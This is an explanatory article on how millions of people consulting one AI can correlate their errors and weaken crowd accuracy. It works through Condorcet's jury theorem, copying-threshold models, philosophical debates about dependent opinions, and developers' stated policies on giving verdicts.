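# Correlated errors and the wisdom of crowds when millions consult one AI

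## Why a crowd's accuracy depends on independent errors

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a group's combined judgment, reached by majority vote or averaging, to be closer to the truth than most of its members' individual judgments. The usual explanation is that people make different mistakes. One person guesses too high and another too low, or one misremembers a fact that another knows, and much of the error cancels when their judgments are combined. This works as long as the mistakes are independent, and a very widely used AI system may make them less so. Suppose several million people ask the same chatbot whether violent crime rose in their country last year. If the chatbot gets it wrong, everyone who believes it is wrong in the same direction, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling.

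A single company's AI already has enough users for correlated errors to matter. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman gave the same number for ChatGPT on stage. That is roughly one in seven people alive. The count is the company's own and includes people who want help with code or a recipe, so it does not show how many users ask about disputed facts or how many believe the reply. Still, one percent of 1.2 billion is twelve million people, more than many national electorates.

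### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority vote on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer depends on the size of the group. The modern form of his theorem, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same probability of answering correctly and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a question makes nobody else's mistake on it more or less likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the correct answer than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

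A person's competence, written p, is the probability that they answer such a question correctly without the AI. If everyone has the same competence and votes independently, each vote is like a toss of the same biased coin. A slight bias towards the truth has little effect on the result when there are only three votes, but among ten thousand, the share of correct votes will almost certainly be very close to p. If p is above one half, the majority will then probably be correct.

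The coin example shows where very large groups end up, but accuracy also rises as a group grows toward that size. Suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of voters. They can change the result only if the original majority led by a single vote. In that case, the original majority is right with probability p, just as if everyone else had split evenly and one last voter had decided. A wrong result then becomes right with probability (1 − p)p², since both newcomers must vote correctly, and a right result becomes wrong with probability p(1 − p)². For p = 0.55, these probabilities are about 0.136 and 0.111. The first is larger whenever p is greater than one half, so adding the two voters makes the group more accurate.

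The gains add up quickly. These are the probabilities that the majority is right, for four levels of competence:

| Competence (p) | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 37% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.55 | 63% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is almost always right. In a group the size of a national electorate, each person needs to be only slightly better than chance for the majority to be reliable. If a million voters are each right 50.1% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

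The top row of the table shows the same theorem in reverse. When p is below one half, newcomers turn more correct majorities wrong than wrong majorities correct, so every enlargement makes the majority less accurate, and the most reliable group has one member. People can do worse than a coin toss when the evidence leads most of those who see it to the wrong answer, as with a forged document or a confident witness who is lying.

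Condorcet's version also assumes that everyone is equally competent, which real people are not. Later proofs relax this assumption but reach a weaker conclusion. As long as average competence exceeds one half, the majority of a huge crowd is still nearly certain to be right, but its accuracy may not improve with every new member, because a newcomer may be a much poorer judge than the existing members. Dependence between errors reduces accuracy more. In the extreme case where 1,001 people with a competence of 0.55 all adopt one member's opinion, their majority is right 55% of the time, because it reflects only one judgment. A group's dependence penalty is the accuracy it would have if its members' errors were independent minus its actual accuracy. Here the penalty is nearly 45 percentage points.

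### Three meanings of independence

Nobody expects copying to be that complete. The harder cases are those in which people make up their own minds but their errors are still correlated. To describe these cases, it helps to distinguish three meanings of "independence".

Causal independence means that no voter's judgment affects another's. Statistical independence, which Condorcet assumed, means that one voter's error carries no information about whether another has erred. Conditional independence is weaker because it requires this only when the circumstances the voters share, such as the evidence they all saw, are held fixed.

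A secret ballot makes votes causally independent, but they can still be statistically dependent. Suppose a town holds a secret ballot among 1,001 residents on whether burglaries rose last year. No resident knows how another voted, but all have read the same local newspaper, whose report on burglary is right four times in five. When the report is right, each resident votes correctly with probability 0.65, because some distrust the paper and others skim it. When it is wrong, the probability is 0.15. Averaged over both cases, competence is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55, as in the third row of the table.

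If one resident turns out to have voted wrongly, the probability that the newspaper was wrong rises from 20% to about 38%, and so the probability that her neighbour voted wrongly rises from 45% to about 54%, even though the two have never spoken. Statisticians call the newspaper a common cause, something that influences many people's judgments at once and so makes their errors alike. A majority of these residents is right about 80% of the time, compared with over 99.9% in the table. Adding residents would not raise that figure, because they would share the same evidence.

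Common causes of this sort are widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, such as a witness report that a whole jury hears; shared concepts and methods; and shared surroundings, such as a hot or noisy room that can impair everyone's judgment. The resulting correlation is usually positive, as in the burglary vote, because one person's correct answer is a sign that the shared circumstances were favourable, so others are more likely to be correct too.

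Conditional independence offers a partial way out. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in 1956 that things which do not affect one another become statistically independent once their common causes are fixed. In the town, that means looking separately at the years when the newspaper was right and the years when it was wrong. Within each group of years the residents' remaining errors are their own, and Condorcet's reasoning applies again. (It applies only because the ballot is secret. If the residents also swayed one another directly, fixing the newspaper's report would not be enough.)

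This repair creates what the encyclopedia describes as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. To make independence believable, one has to hold many circumstances fixed, ideally every common cause. But the more one fixes, the more certain it becomes that most people go wrong in some of the resulting cases. The townspeople have a competence of 0.55 over all years together. When the years are split by what the newspaper printed, competence is 0.65 in most of them and 0.15 in the rest. In the years when it is 0.15, the theorem implies that a bigger turnout makes the wrong result more certain.

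The same argument applies if each resident consults a chatbot at home instead of reading the newspaper. Their errors are still alike, even though the ballot is secret, the residents have not talked to each other, and each may sincerely feel that he looked into the matter himself. Textbooks and television news are shared causes of error too. A chatbot may differ from them in its range, because one system answers questions about burglary, vaccines, tax law and medieval history. The same source can therefore shape a person's judgments on subjects that used to have different sources.

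### Verdicts, and what developers have decided about them

If the problem is that millions of people adopt one answer, an obvious remedy is for the AI to withhold its verdict, meaning its statement of which answer is correct. It would still set out the evidence and arguments. Asked about burglaries, for example, it would present the police figures and the victim surveys, explain why they might differ, and leave the conclusion to the reader.

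Developers already do something close to this on a narrower set of questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the fullest public reasoning. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from those models and plays a central part in their training. By default, Claude is to observe "norms of professional reticence" about its own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, though it may discuss the arguments. More generally, it is to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage people to think for themselves.

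Anthropic wants Claude to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence well and that do not lead to excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". One reason it gives is that Claude is "talking with a large number of people at once", so nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. This concern is close to the one in Condorcet's theorem but not identical. A crowd loses accuracy when people who share a source also share its mistakes, but views can also grow more alike because everyone has come to see the truth, which does not reduce accuracy.

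Claude's reticence covers opinions on hot-button issues, but Anthropic says Claude may still share views and say that some things are false. The company calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy epistemic cowardice and considers them a breach of honesty. So Claude surveys the arguments when asked about the morality of abortion, but it can answer whether burglaries rose, even if two parties bitterly dispute it. Jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes. Whether burglaries rose is plainly such a question, but philosophers disagree about whether moral questions are. Claude is therefore most reticent on the questions where it is least certain that the theorems apply, and has more freedom to give a verdict on disputed matters of fact, where they apply best.

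OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it grouped the relevant principles under the heading of seeking the truth together. Models should not steer users with an agenda, and they should default to objectivity on disputed matters. OpenAI's stated aim was to empower users to make their own best decisions. That reason concerns each user individually, so it would apply equally to an assistant with one customer. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reported that the new version also counts refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda. An objective answer to a factual question may well be a verdict, so this principle supports withholding verdicts less than it might first seem to.

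A general policy of withholding verdicts on disputed facts would thus go much further than Anthropic's reticence about opinions. It could also leave people with false beliefs that a plain answer from a well-informed AI would have corrected. The benefit is uncertain, because withholding removes one common cause, the AI's conclusion, but leaves another, the evidence that the same AI picks and arranges for everyone who asks. The encyclopedia similarly notes that when people deliberate and pool their sources, their judgments come to rest on more similar grounds, while each person's own grounds become broader. An AI that lays out the evidence may have both effects on several million people in an afternoon, and the theorem alone does not settle which is larger.

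Two questions remain, and both are partly empirical. How much accuracy does a crowd lose when its members take their answers from one AI, after weighing the AI's own accuracy against the lost independence? If the AI shows people the evidence but not its verdict, do their errors become independent again, or do they keep making the same mistakes?

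## Voters who copy one adviser's answer

The simplest way to calculate how much accuracy a crowd loses to a shared AI is to assume that some members copy the AI's answer and the others ignore it. Real users don't divide so neatly, since they may half-remember a reply or use it to settle a doubt they already had. But the simple version can be solved exactly, and statisticians and political scientists worked out most of it decades before chatbots existed. In their work, the adviser was an opinion leader, such as a pundit or party leader, whose view many voters adopt as their own.

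### The copying model

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes an early model of this copying, which Owen worked out in 1980 under the name "Think for Yourself, John". Each member of a group votes with one designated member, the guru, with a fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. In their example, everyone, including the guru, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and each member has a 20% chance of copying the guru. The majority is then right only 60% of the time, no more often than one member judging alone, however large the group. Without the copying, Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority of a large group would almost always be right.

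Later work usually starts from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989), which covers both juries and machines that work only if most of their parts do. In this model too, voters depend on one another because of a single leader, who is exactly as competent as everyone else. An AI may be much more accurate than the average user, or less accurate, so the version needed here gives the adviser its own accuracy.

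On each yes-or-no question, the AI is right with probability a. Each voter copies its answer with probability c, the following rate, and otherwise judges alone and is right with probability p. The AI has no vote. In a crowd of millions, the share who copy will be almost exactly c, and the share of the others who answer correctly will be almost exactly p. The result is therefore almost certain once the AI has answered, which leaves two cases to work through, one where the AI is right and one where it is wrong.

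If the AI is right, all the copiers are right, and so is a fraction p of the rest. The correct share of the vote is c + (1 − c)p, which is above one half whenever p is. If the AI is wrong, all the copiers are wrong, and the correct share is only (1 − c)p. The majority is still right if (1 − c)p is greater than 1/2, which rearranges to

c < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Competence (p) | Following rate above which a wrong AI means a wrong majority |
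|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 44% |

Below the threshold, the majority of a very large crowd is right whatever the AI answers. Above it, the majority is right exactly when the AI is, so its accuracy equals a. With p = 0.55, a large electorate is almost always right if 8% of voters copy the AI, but no more reliable than the AI if 10% do. In a country with 50 million voters, the threshold is about 4.5 million copiers.

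The formula does not include the AI's accuracy. That accuracy determines how often the crowd has to outvote a wrong answer, but whether the crowd can do so depends only on p and c. Even if everyone who judged alone were always right, the AI's wrong answer would win whenever more than half the crowd copied it.

*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the threshold to elections with any number of options, voters of unequal competence, and ballots on which people may approve several options. Competence is the margin, Δp, between the average voter's chance of approving the correct option and the chance of approving any particular wrong one. A large enough crowd finds the correct option as long as the rate of following is below Δp/(Δp + 1). With two options and one vote each, the margin is 2p − 1 and the threshold becomes the formula above.

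They also calculated how large the crowd must be. If p = 0.7 and the majority must be right at least 90% of the time, however bad the adviser, their formula gives 29 voters if nobody copies, 320 if 20% do, and about 72,000 if 28% do, which is just under the threshold. These are upper limits, and in simulations the crowds needed were typically several times smaller. Still, copying can harm a committee's decisions at rates that would be harmless in a national electorate.

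The threshold changes if the copiers would have been more or less accurate than everyone else on their own. Suppose p averages 0.7 over the whole crowd, but the copiers would otherwise have guessed at random. They give up fewer correct answers by copying, so the threshold rises from 29% to 40%. If the copiers would otherwise have been right 90% of the time, it falls to 22%.

People might also copy more selectively than the model allows. Only the AI's wrong answers threaten the majority, so the rate that matters is how often people copy the AI when it is wrong. In a crowd with p = 0.6, members could copy nearly all of the AI's correct answers, and the majority would stay correct as long as fewer than 17% of them copied its wrong ones. People's ability to notice the AI's mistakes therefore matters more than how often they agree with it overall. An experiment can estimate how often people copy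 wrong answers by measuring the share of those who at first disagreed with a wrong AI and then switched to its answer.

### When copying helps

In the model so far, the AI cannot help a very large crowd, because people are right more often than not on every question and so their majority hardly ever errs. But an AI might help on questions where misleading evidence leads most people to the wrong answer.

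Suppose a crowd of millions faces two kinds of question. Ordinary questions make up 80% of the total, and on these p is 0.7. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and p is 0.45. The AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the results follow from them by the arithmetic above.

| Following rate (c) | Average person's accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Dependence penalty |
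|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 70% | 98% | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 90% | 10 points |

When nobody copies, the majority is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one, so it scores 80%. If each member were right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would score practically 100%. The 20-point gap exists even without an AI, because the same evidence misleads most of the crowd.

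When 20% of voters copy the AI, the majority is still right on ordinary questions even if the AI is wrong, because 70% of the other voters answer correctly, and they make up 80% × 70% = 56% of the crowd. On misleading questions, only 45% of the other voters answer correctly, but when the AI is right, the copiers raise the correct share to 20% + (80% × 45%) = 56%. The majority is now wrong only when the evidence is misleading and the AI is also wrong, which happens on 20% × 10% = 2% of questions.

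When half the crowd copies the AI, only 35% of people are right on an ordinary question that the AI gets wrong. The majority repeats every one of the AI's mistakes, and its accuracy falls eight points to the AI's own 90%. Average individual accuracy continues to rise, from 70% to 77.5%, so someone who tested users one at a time might conclude that more copying was better.

The majority's accuracy rises when c passes 9%, because the AI's right answers then start to win on misleading questions, and falls when c passes 29%, because its wrong answers then start to win on ordinary ones. Heavy copying still beats no copying in this example, but only because the AI is right 90% of the time and the crowd alone is right 80%. If the AI were right 75% of the time, heavy copying would lower the majority's accuracy from 80% to 75%, though light copying would still raise it to 95%.

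The peak at 98% also requires the crowd and the AI to fail on mostly different questions. Suppose the AI still gets 10% of all questions wrong, but all of its mistakes are on misleading questions, so it answers every ordinary question and half of the misleading ones correctly. Each person's average accuracy is the same as in the table, but the majority scores 90% at both following rates. The AI raises the majority's score by ten points, but the majority can't correct any of the AI's errors because most people are wrong on those questions too. If all the AI's mistakes were on ordinary questions, light copying would give a perfect score. An AI that learned largely from what people have written may well repeat some of their misconceptions, so the overlap matters as much as the AI's overall accuracy.

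A moderate following rate is not always good either. Suppose the misleading questions are more deceptive, so that only 25% of people answer them correctly alone, and 30% of the crowd copies the AI. On ordinary questions, a wrong AI reduces the share of correct votes to 49%, just short of a majority. On misleading questions, a correct AI raises the share only to 47.5%. The majority is therefore right 72% of the time, compared with 80% with no AI and 90% if everyone copied the AI on every question.

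### Why a small correlation is enough

Copying can do this much damage even when voters' errors look almost independent. Suppose a voter deciding alone is right with probability p = 0.6, the AI is right with probability a = 0.9, and each voter copies the AI with probability c = 0.3. Each voter is then right 72% of the time when the AI is right and 42% of the time when it is wrong, which averages to 69%. Two voters are both right on 48.4% of questions, compared with 47.6% if their errors were independent.

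The difference, 0.0081, is the covariance of their answers, and in this model it always equals c²a(1 − a). Dividing it by the variance of a single voter's answer, 0.69 × 0.31, gives a correlation of about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the two are always right or wrong together. Detecting such a small correlation by comparing pairs of voters would take a lot of data. Yet the majority is right only 90% of the time, because the share of voters who copy the adviser, 30%, is well above the 17% threshold for p = 0.6. If errors were independent, the majority of a very large crowd whose members were each right 69% of the time would almost never be wrong.

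A larger crowd does not fix this. In a crowd of N people, each voter's individual luck contributes about 0.21/N to the variance in the share of correct answers from question to question, which is negligible when N is a million. The covariance between voters contributes 0.0081 at any crowd size. As the crowd grows, the correct share therefore approaches 72% on nine questions in ten and 42% on the tenth, where the majority is wrong, instead of settling at 69% on every question.

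In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proved that a very large crowd will reach the correct answer even if its members' errors are substantially correlated, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows and average competence does not fall too fast. The proof covers averages of numerical estimates as well as votes. The covariance condition is plausible when people influence only those around them, because two people picked at random from a bigger population are less likely to have affected each other. Pivato showed that it holds in social networks that are not too densely connected. It also holds when people deliberate and repeatedly shift towards one another's opinions, as long as nobody has too much influence.

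If a fixed share of every population copies one AI, that condition is not met, because the votes of two strangers at opposite ends of the country are as strongly correlated as those of two neighbours. Competing AIs would reduce the covariance if their mistakes differed, but AIs that always made the same mistakes would have the same effect as one, as Karge and colleagues observe of opinion leaders in general.

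Pivato's condition guarantees success, but a crowd can succeed without it. If the following rate falls to 10%, with p = 0.6 and a = 0.9 as before, the covariance is smaller but still does not shrink as the crowd grows. The majority is nevertheless almost always right, because 54% of people answer correctly even when the AI is wrong. With p = 0.9, a = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the correlation is 0.09, more than twice as high as in the harmful case, but it does no harm. The majority's accuracy depends on whether the correct share falls below one half when the common source is wrong, which the correlation alone does not determine.

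A low enough average correlation does, however, guarantee that the majority is of some use. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion holds if the average covariance is small enough, and Pivato treats this as a special case of his own theorem. Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity falls far below its mean, gives an explicit limit for a weaker conclusion, that the majority is more accurate than the average voter. If the average voter's accuracy m, with copying included, is above one half, the majority of a very large crowd is more accurate than its average member whenever the average correlation is below (1 − 1/(2m))². The limit is about 0.008 for m = 0.55, 0.028 for m = 0.6 and 0.082 for m = 0.7.

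These limits are the squares of the copying thresholds because the correlation between two voters is c² when the AI is exactly as accurate as they are. In the 1983 guru example, a following rate of 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.04. That is over the limit of 0.028 for people who are right 60% of the time, and the majority was no better than a single member. In the crowd with m = 0.69, a correlation of about 0.04 is under the limit of 0.076. Its majority is right 90% of the time, which beats the average member's 69% but is still far from infallible.

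Two crowds with similar correlations can also differ because their correlations have different sources. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models jurors who become more alike by forming a consensus without a leader. In this model, the correlation between any two of n jurors can be at most about 2/(n − 1). For 1,001 jurors the limit is about 0.002, so jurors in large juries are nearly independent and Condorcet's result holds again. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute the low limit mainly to the assumption that jurors are interchangeable.

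The copying model casts doubt on that explanation, because its voters are also interchangeable and their correlation stays at 0.04 whatever the size of the electorate. The ceiling seems to come instead from another simplification in Kaniovski and Zaigraev's model, which sets all correlations among groups of three or more jurors to zero. An adviser that many people copy creates such correlations, because one wrong answer can mislead hundreds of thousands of people on the same question. They say that their model suits committees better than electorates.

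### Can a good adviser make a crowd worse?

Deferring to a leader does not always damage a crowd's independence, though the copying model might suggest that it does. In *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), the philosopher David Estlund pointed out that the theorem requires only statistical independence, and that two voters can respond to the same leader without violating it. He was disputing a view he found in John Rawls and others, that votes cannot be independent once voters influence one another or share influences.

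His proof is an example with a leader who does not vote and is right 80% of the time. At first, two voters ignore the leader and are each right 55% of the time. Then they begin to defer to the leader a little. Out of 100 questions, the leader is right on 80. On those, both voters are right 26 times, exactly one is right 48 times, and neither is right 6 times. On the other 20, both voters are right 10 times and both are wrong 10 times.

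Each voter is now right on 60 questions, so deference has made both more competent. They are both right on 36, which is 60% of 60%, so their errors are independent. If the members of a 101-person jury improved as much and their errors stayed independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time instead of 84%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on an odd pattern. The two voters disagree more often than chance would produce when the leader is right, and always agree when the leader is wrong. The extra disagreement exactly cancels both the extra agreement and the covariance that the leader's influence creates. People who copied the leader at random, as in the copying model, would never produce this pattern. Their errors would be independent only if the leader were always right or always wrong.

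The cancellation also becomes impossible in a large crowd. On a yes-or-no question, two people can disagree more often than chance, but a third has to side with one of them. The most disagreement a large crowd can have is an even split, which leaves the average covariance only very slightly below zero, so it can offset almost none of the covariance that comes from a shared response to the leader. With a million voters and an adviser that is right 90% of the time, every pair could be independent only if the average voter's chance of being right differed by at most a small fraction of one percentage point between when the adviser is right and when it is wrong. Estlund's claim that deference can raise competence applies to crowds of any size, but his claim that it can do so without loss of independence applies only to small groups or to influence so slight that it hardly matters.

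*Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, working paper 2022, published in *Analysis* in 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that reliable leaders can be bad for a crowd and unreliable ones good for it. The argument begins with voters who know how accurate the leader is and reason about it correctly. Suppose a voter with p = 0.6 thinks the answer is yes, while an AI with a = 0.9 says no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the AI is right is (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%. The voter does best to switch, and so does everyone else who disagrees with the AI. The vote is then unanimous and right 90% of the time, whereas the crowd would have been right almost always if everyone had ignored the AI. If the AI were less accurate than the voters, they would all rightly ignore it, and Condorcet's theorem would apply as usual.

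Each voter has a good reason to copy the adviser, because doing so makes his own vote more likely to be right. But the crowd loses the separate information that the individual judgments contained. Cato and Inoue assume that people vote for whatever they sincerely believe, without considering how their votes will combine. A voter who cared only about the majority's accuracy would do better to vote on his own judgment, if he could count on the others to do the same.

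Since real people do not reason so exactly, Cato and Inoue also tried a version in which better leaders merely attract more followers. With p = 0.55, a good leader is right 80% of the time and 20% of voters follow, while a bad leader is right 60% of the time and 5% follow. Only the good leader's following exceeds the 9% threshold, so in a very large crowd the majority is right 80% of the time with the good leader and almost always with the bad one. In smaller crowds, the good leader can be better. A calculation with their numbers shows that among 51 voters, the majority is right about 82% of the time with the good leader and 76% with the bad one, but among 399 voters the figures are about 80% and 93%.

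The paradox therefore depends on the crowd doing very well without an adviser. In the example with misleading questions, the majority is right 80% of the time if it ignores its adviser and 90% of the time if half the crowd copies an adviser that is 90% accurate. The paradox also depends on people being able to tell good leaders from bad ones, as they can in the Cato and Inoue model. An AI could attract trust through fluent prose or convenience without being especially accurate. If 20% of people with p = 0.55 copied an AI that was right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right 60% of the time, which is worse than either case Cato and Inoue compare.

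Some influence may help a group even if more would harm it, a possibility that lies between Estlund's optimism and this paradox. *Optimizing political influence* (Mulligan 2022) models a leader whose influence raises voters' competence but also makes their errors more alike, with both effects following an S-shaped curve as influence increases. In the model, unlimited influence is never best for the group's accuracy. Depending on the circumstances, the leader should exert either no influence or a limited amount. In the three-row example above, a modest following rate likewise gives the best result. If p is above one half on every question, a very large crowd has nothing to gain from the leader's influence.

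Mulligan's conclusion seems more robust than any particular level of influence calculated from his model. The curves are assumed, not measured from voters, and he notes that other curves with the same general shape can produce many equally good levels of influence where his produce one. A developer deciding how firmly its AI should state a verdict would face a similar trade-off, but would need evidence from outside the model on how fast firmness raises accuracy compared with how fast it makes people's errors alike.

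Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, quantifies the same trade-off by asking when a group that copies less outperforms a group that knows more. He lets following rates differ between voters and finds that his guaranteed minimum accuracy depends on these rates only through their average. Suppose two equally large groups start with p = 0.6 and an average following rate of 10%. If one raises its competence to 0.65, his formula implies that the other can match it by reducing its average following rate to 2.5%. In both groups, 58.5% of voters will then be right when the leader is wrong.

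The guarantee covers the worst case, so the formula leaves out the occasions when the leader is right and copying helps. For an adviser that is right 90% of the time, those are most occasions. Karge's model also keeps people's own competence separate from the leader's influence, so copying replaces their judgment and never improves it, whereas in Mulligan's model influence makes voters more competent.

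These authors disagree less about the mathematics than about what a crowd would know without its adviser and what people do with the advice. If the unaided majority is already reliable on nearly every question, Cato and Inoue are right that a trusted adviser can only bring a very large crowd down to the adviser's level. If the unaided majority is often wrong, an adviser that is right on those questions can make up for a good deal of lost independence. It also matters whether an AI gives people an answer to copy or helps them judge for themselves. An explanation that raised competence from 0.6 to 0.7, while leaving people's remaining errors independent, would raise the tolerable following rate from 17% to 29%. The copying model cannot show whether an AI's explanation would do that, because it cannot represent an explanation that misleads everyone who reads it.

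## How much a thousand matching opinions prove

Copying can also mislead people outside the crowd. A man who doesn't know whether burglaries rose last year may notice that all his friends think they did, or read that most people in a poll think so, and conclude that burglaries probably rose. The strength of this evidence depends on how the others reached their opinion.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. One strategy is to count how many other experts side with each. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but an onlooker who already knows his opinion learns nothing more from theirs. Goldman was partly criticising a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner in which every opinion better than a random guess adds a little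 to the onlooker's confidence, so each new follower would make the guru's opinion more convincing.

### Counting in odds

Goldman's argument rests on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is right mean a probability of 90%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is right divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. If someone who is right 60% of the time says yes to a yes-or-no question, the likelihood ratio of that answer is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

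Goldman gives no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose an onlooker starts with even odds and then hears ten people say yes. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, each yes multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 1.5, and all ten raise them to about 58 to 1.

If the ten people are instead repeating an AI that is right 90% of the time, the AI's answer alone takes the odds to 9 to 1. The first person would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so his likelihood ratio is 1/1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The same is true of everyone else who repeats it, even if a million people do. Six independent people who agreed would give odds of about 11 to 1, so if they all said no while a million people repeated the AI's yes, the onlooker should lean slightly towards no.

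Goldman points out that someone who agrees with a source only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds no evidence if he is equally likely to agree whether the source is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, a believer must be more likely to share the source's opinion when it is true than when it is false. He might be if he found out for himself, as a second eyewitness would, or if he listened to the source's reasons and looked for objections the source had missed.

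### Followers who choose their source

The philosopher David Coady disagreed with Goldman. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he rejected what he called the non-independence principle, which holds that the opinions of such followers add nothing, and gave a qualified defence of going by the numbers. One of his examples, recounted in Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is a weather forecaster whom many sensible people believe. These people may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters, so their trust is a reason to trust her.

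This is a fair point, but such followers can add only so much. Suppose the onlooker thinks there is an even chance that an AI is right 90% of the time and an even chance that it is no better than a coin toss. Its answer then has a 70% chance of being right, which is odds of a little over 2 to 1. If many good judges of sources rely on the AI, he can become confident that it is the accurate kind, and the odds that its answer is right approach 9 to 1. They can't go higher, however many followers he meets, because their trust can show at most that the AI is right 90% of the time. Goldman's calculation takes the source's reliability as already known, and in that case these followers add nothing.

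In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) distinguishes trusting a source from agreeing with it. For example, Chad, a student in a logic exam, decides that Beth is good at logic and copies her answer. His good opinion of Beth supports her answer, but it would do so even if he had been ill and missed the exam. An AI's popularity similarly supports its answers, but only weakly, because people also choose an AI for its price or convenience. Once independent tests have measured its accuracy, the number of users adds very little evidence.

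### Followers who check the answer

In an objection published in 2013, Jennifer Lackey argues that people's opinions count as further evidence even when they rest completely on a source, if those people think critically about it. As Barnett explains it, they assess how reliable the source is, watch for reasons to doubt it and compare what it says with what they already believe. Lackey agrees that a parrot's opinion adds nothing, but she says this is because a parrot is irrational, since he would believe his source however unreliable it was.

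Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They have good evidence that the method works and may never have met. If they all say a particular bird is male, an onlooker should still be only 90% confident, because anyone who used the method would have said the same. If one woman judges the bird by its head movements, a method that is also right 90% of the time, and says it is female, the onlooker should be undecided. Similarly, a million people who sensibly rely on one AI could be balanced by one person who asked a different, equally accurate AI.

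By Barnett's test, a second opinion adds nothing if an onlooker could have been certain in advance that the second person would agree with the first. But suppose Chad checks Beth's answers and has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake. He always agrees when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right. If Beth is right five times in six, the odds rise from 5:1 to 10:1. Agreement from an equally good student who worked independently would have raised them to 25:1. If Chad checks every answer but never changes one, his agreement adds nothing.

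Barnett therefore accepts Lackey's point that a critical follower can add evidence, but defends the principle that a completely dependent one cannot. Their disagreement is partly about what "dependent" means. The weight an onlooker should give a follower's agreement depends on how much more likely the follower is to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

### When the same mistakes fool everyone

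The evidence from even modestly discerning users seems to add up quickly. Suppose ten people ask an AI the same question, and each accepts a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If they judge independently, ten acceptances multiply the odds by about 110, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 990 to 1. The ten users would then provide more evidence together than the AI itself, even though each is fooled by half of its mistakes.

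The calculation requires the ten people's errors to be independent, which thinking in private does not guarantee. Wright (2024), in *Value of independence between experts*, criticises a purported proof that more autonomous experts form more reliable groups, partly because it equates deciding for oneself with probabilistic independence. The residents who read the same newspaper each decided for themselves in a secret ballot, but they still made similar errors.

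In *What to Believe Now*, Coady argued that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because each hearer passes it on only if it seems plausible. Alexandra (2014), reviewing the book, replied that a group with the same false beliefs will find the same false rumours plausible, as with the blood libel in medieval Europe. A similar objection applies to people who check an AI's answer. Nearly everyone may be suspicious of an impossible date but accept a false claim that fits what most people already believe.

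Suppose some of the AI's mistakes are convincing enough that people accept them 80% of the time, as often as they accept right answers. They accept its other mistakes less often, so the average over all its mistakes is still 50%. Within each group, people judge independently of one another.

| Share of the AI's mistakes that are convincing | Odds that its answer is right after ten acceptances | Odds after a thousand acceptances |
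|---|---|---|
| None | 990 to 1 | Practically certain |
| 10% | 86 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 25% | 36 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 50% | 18 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

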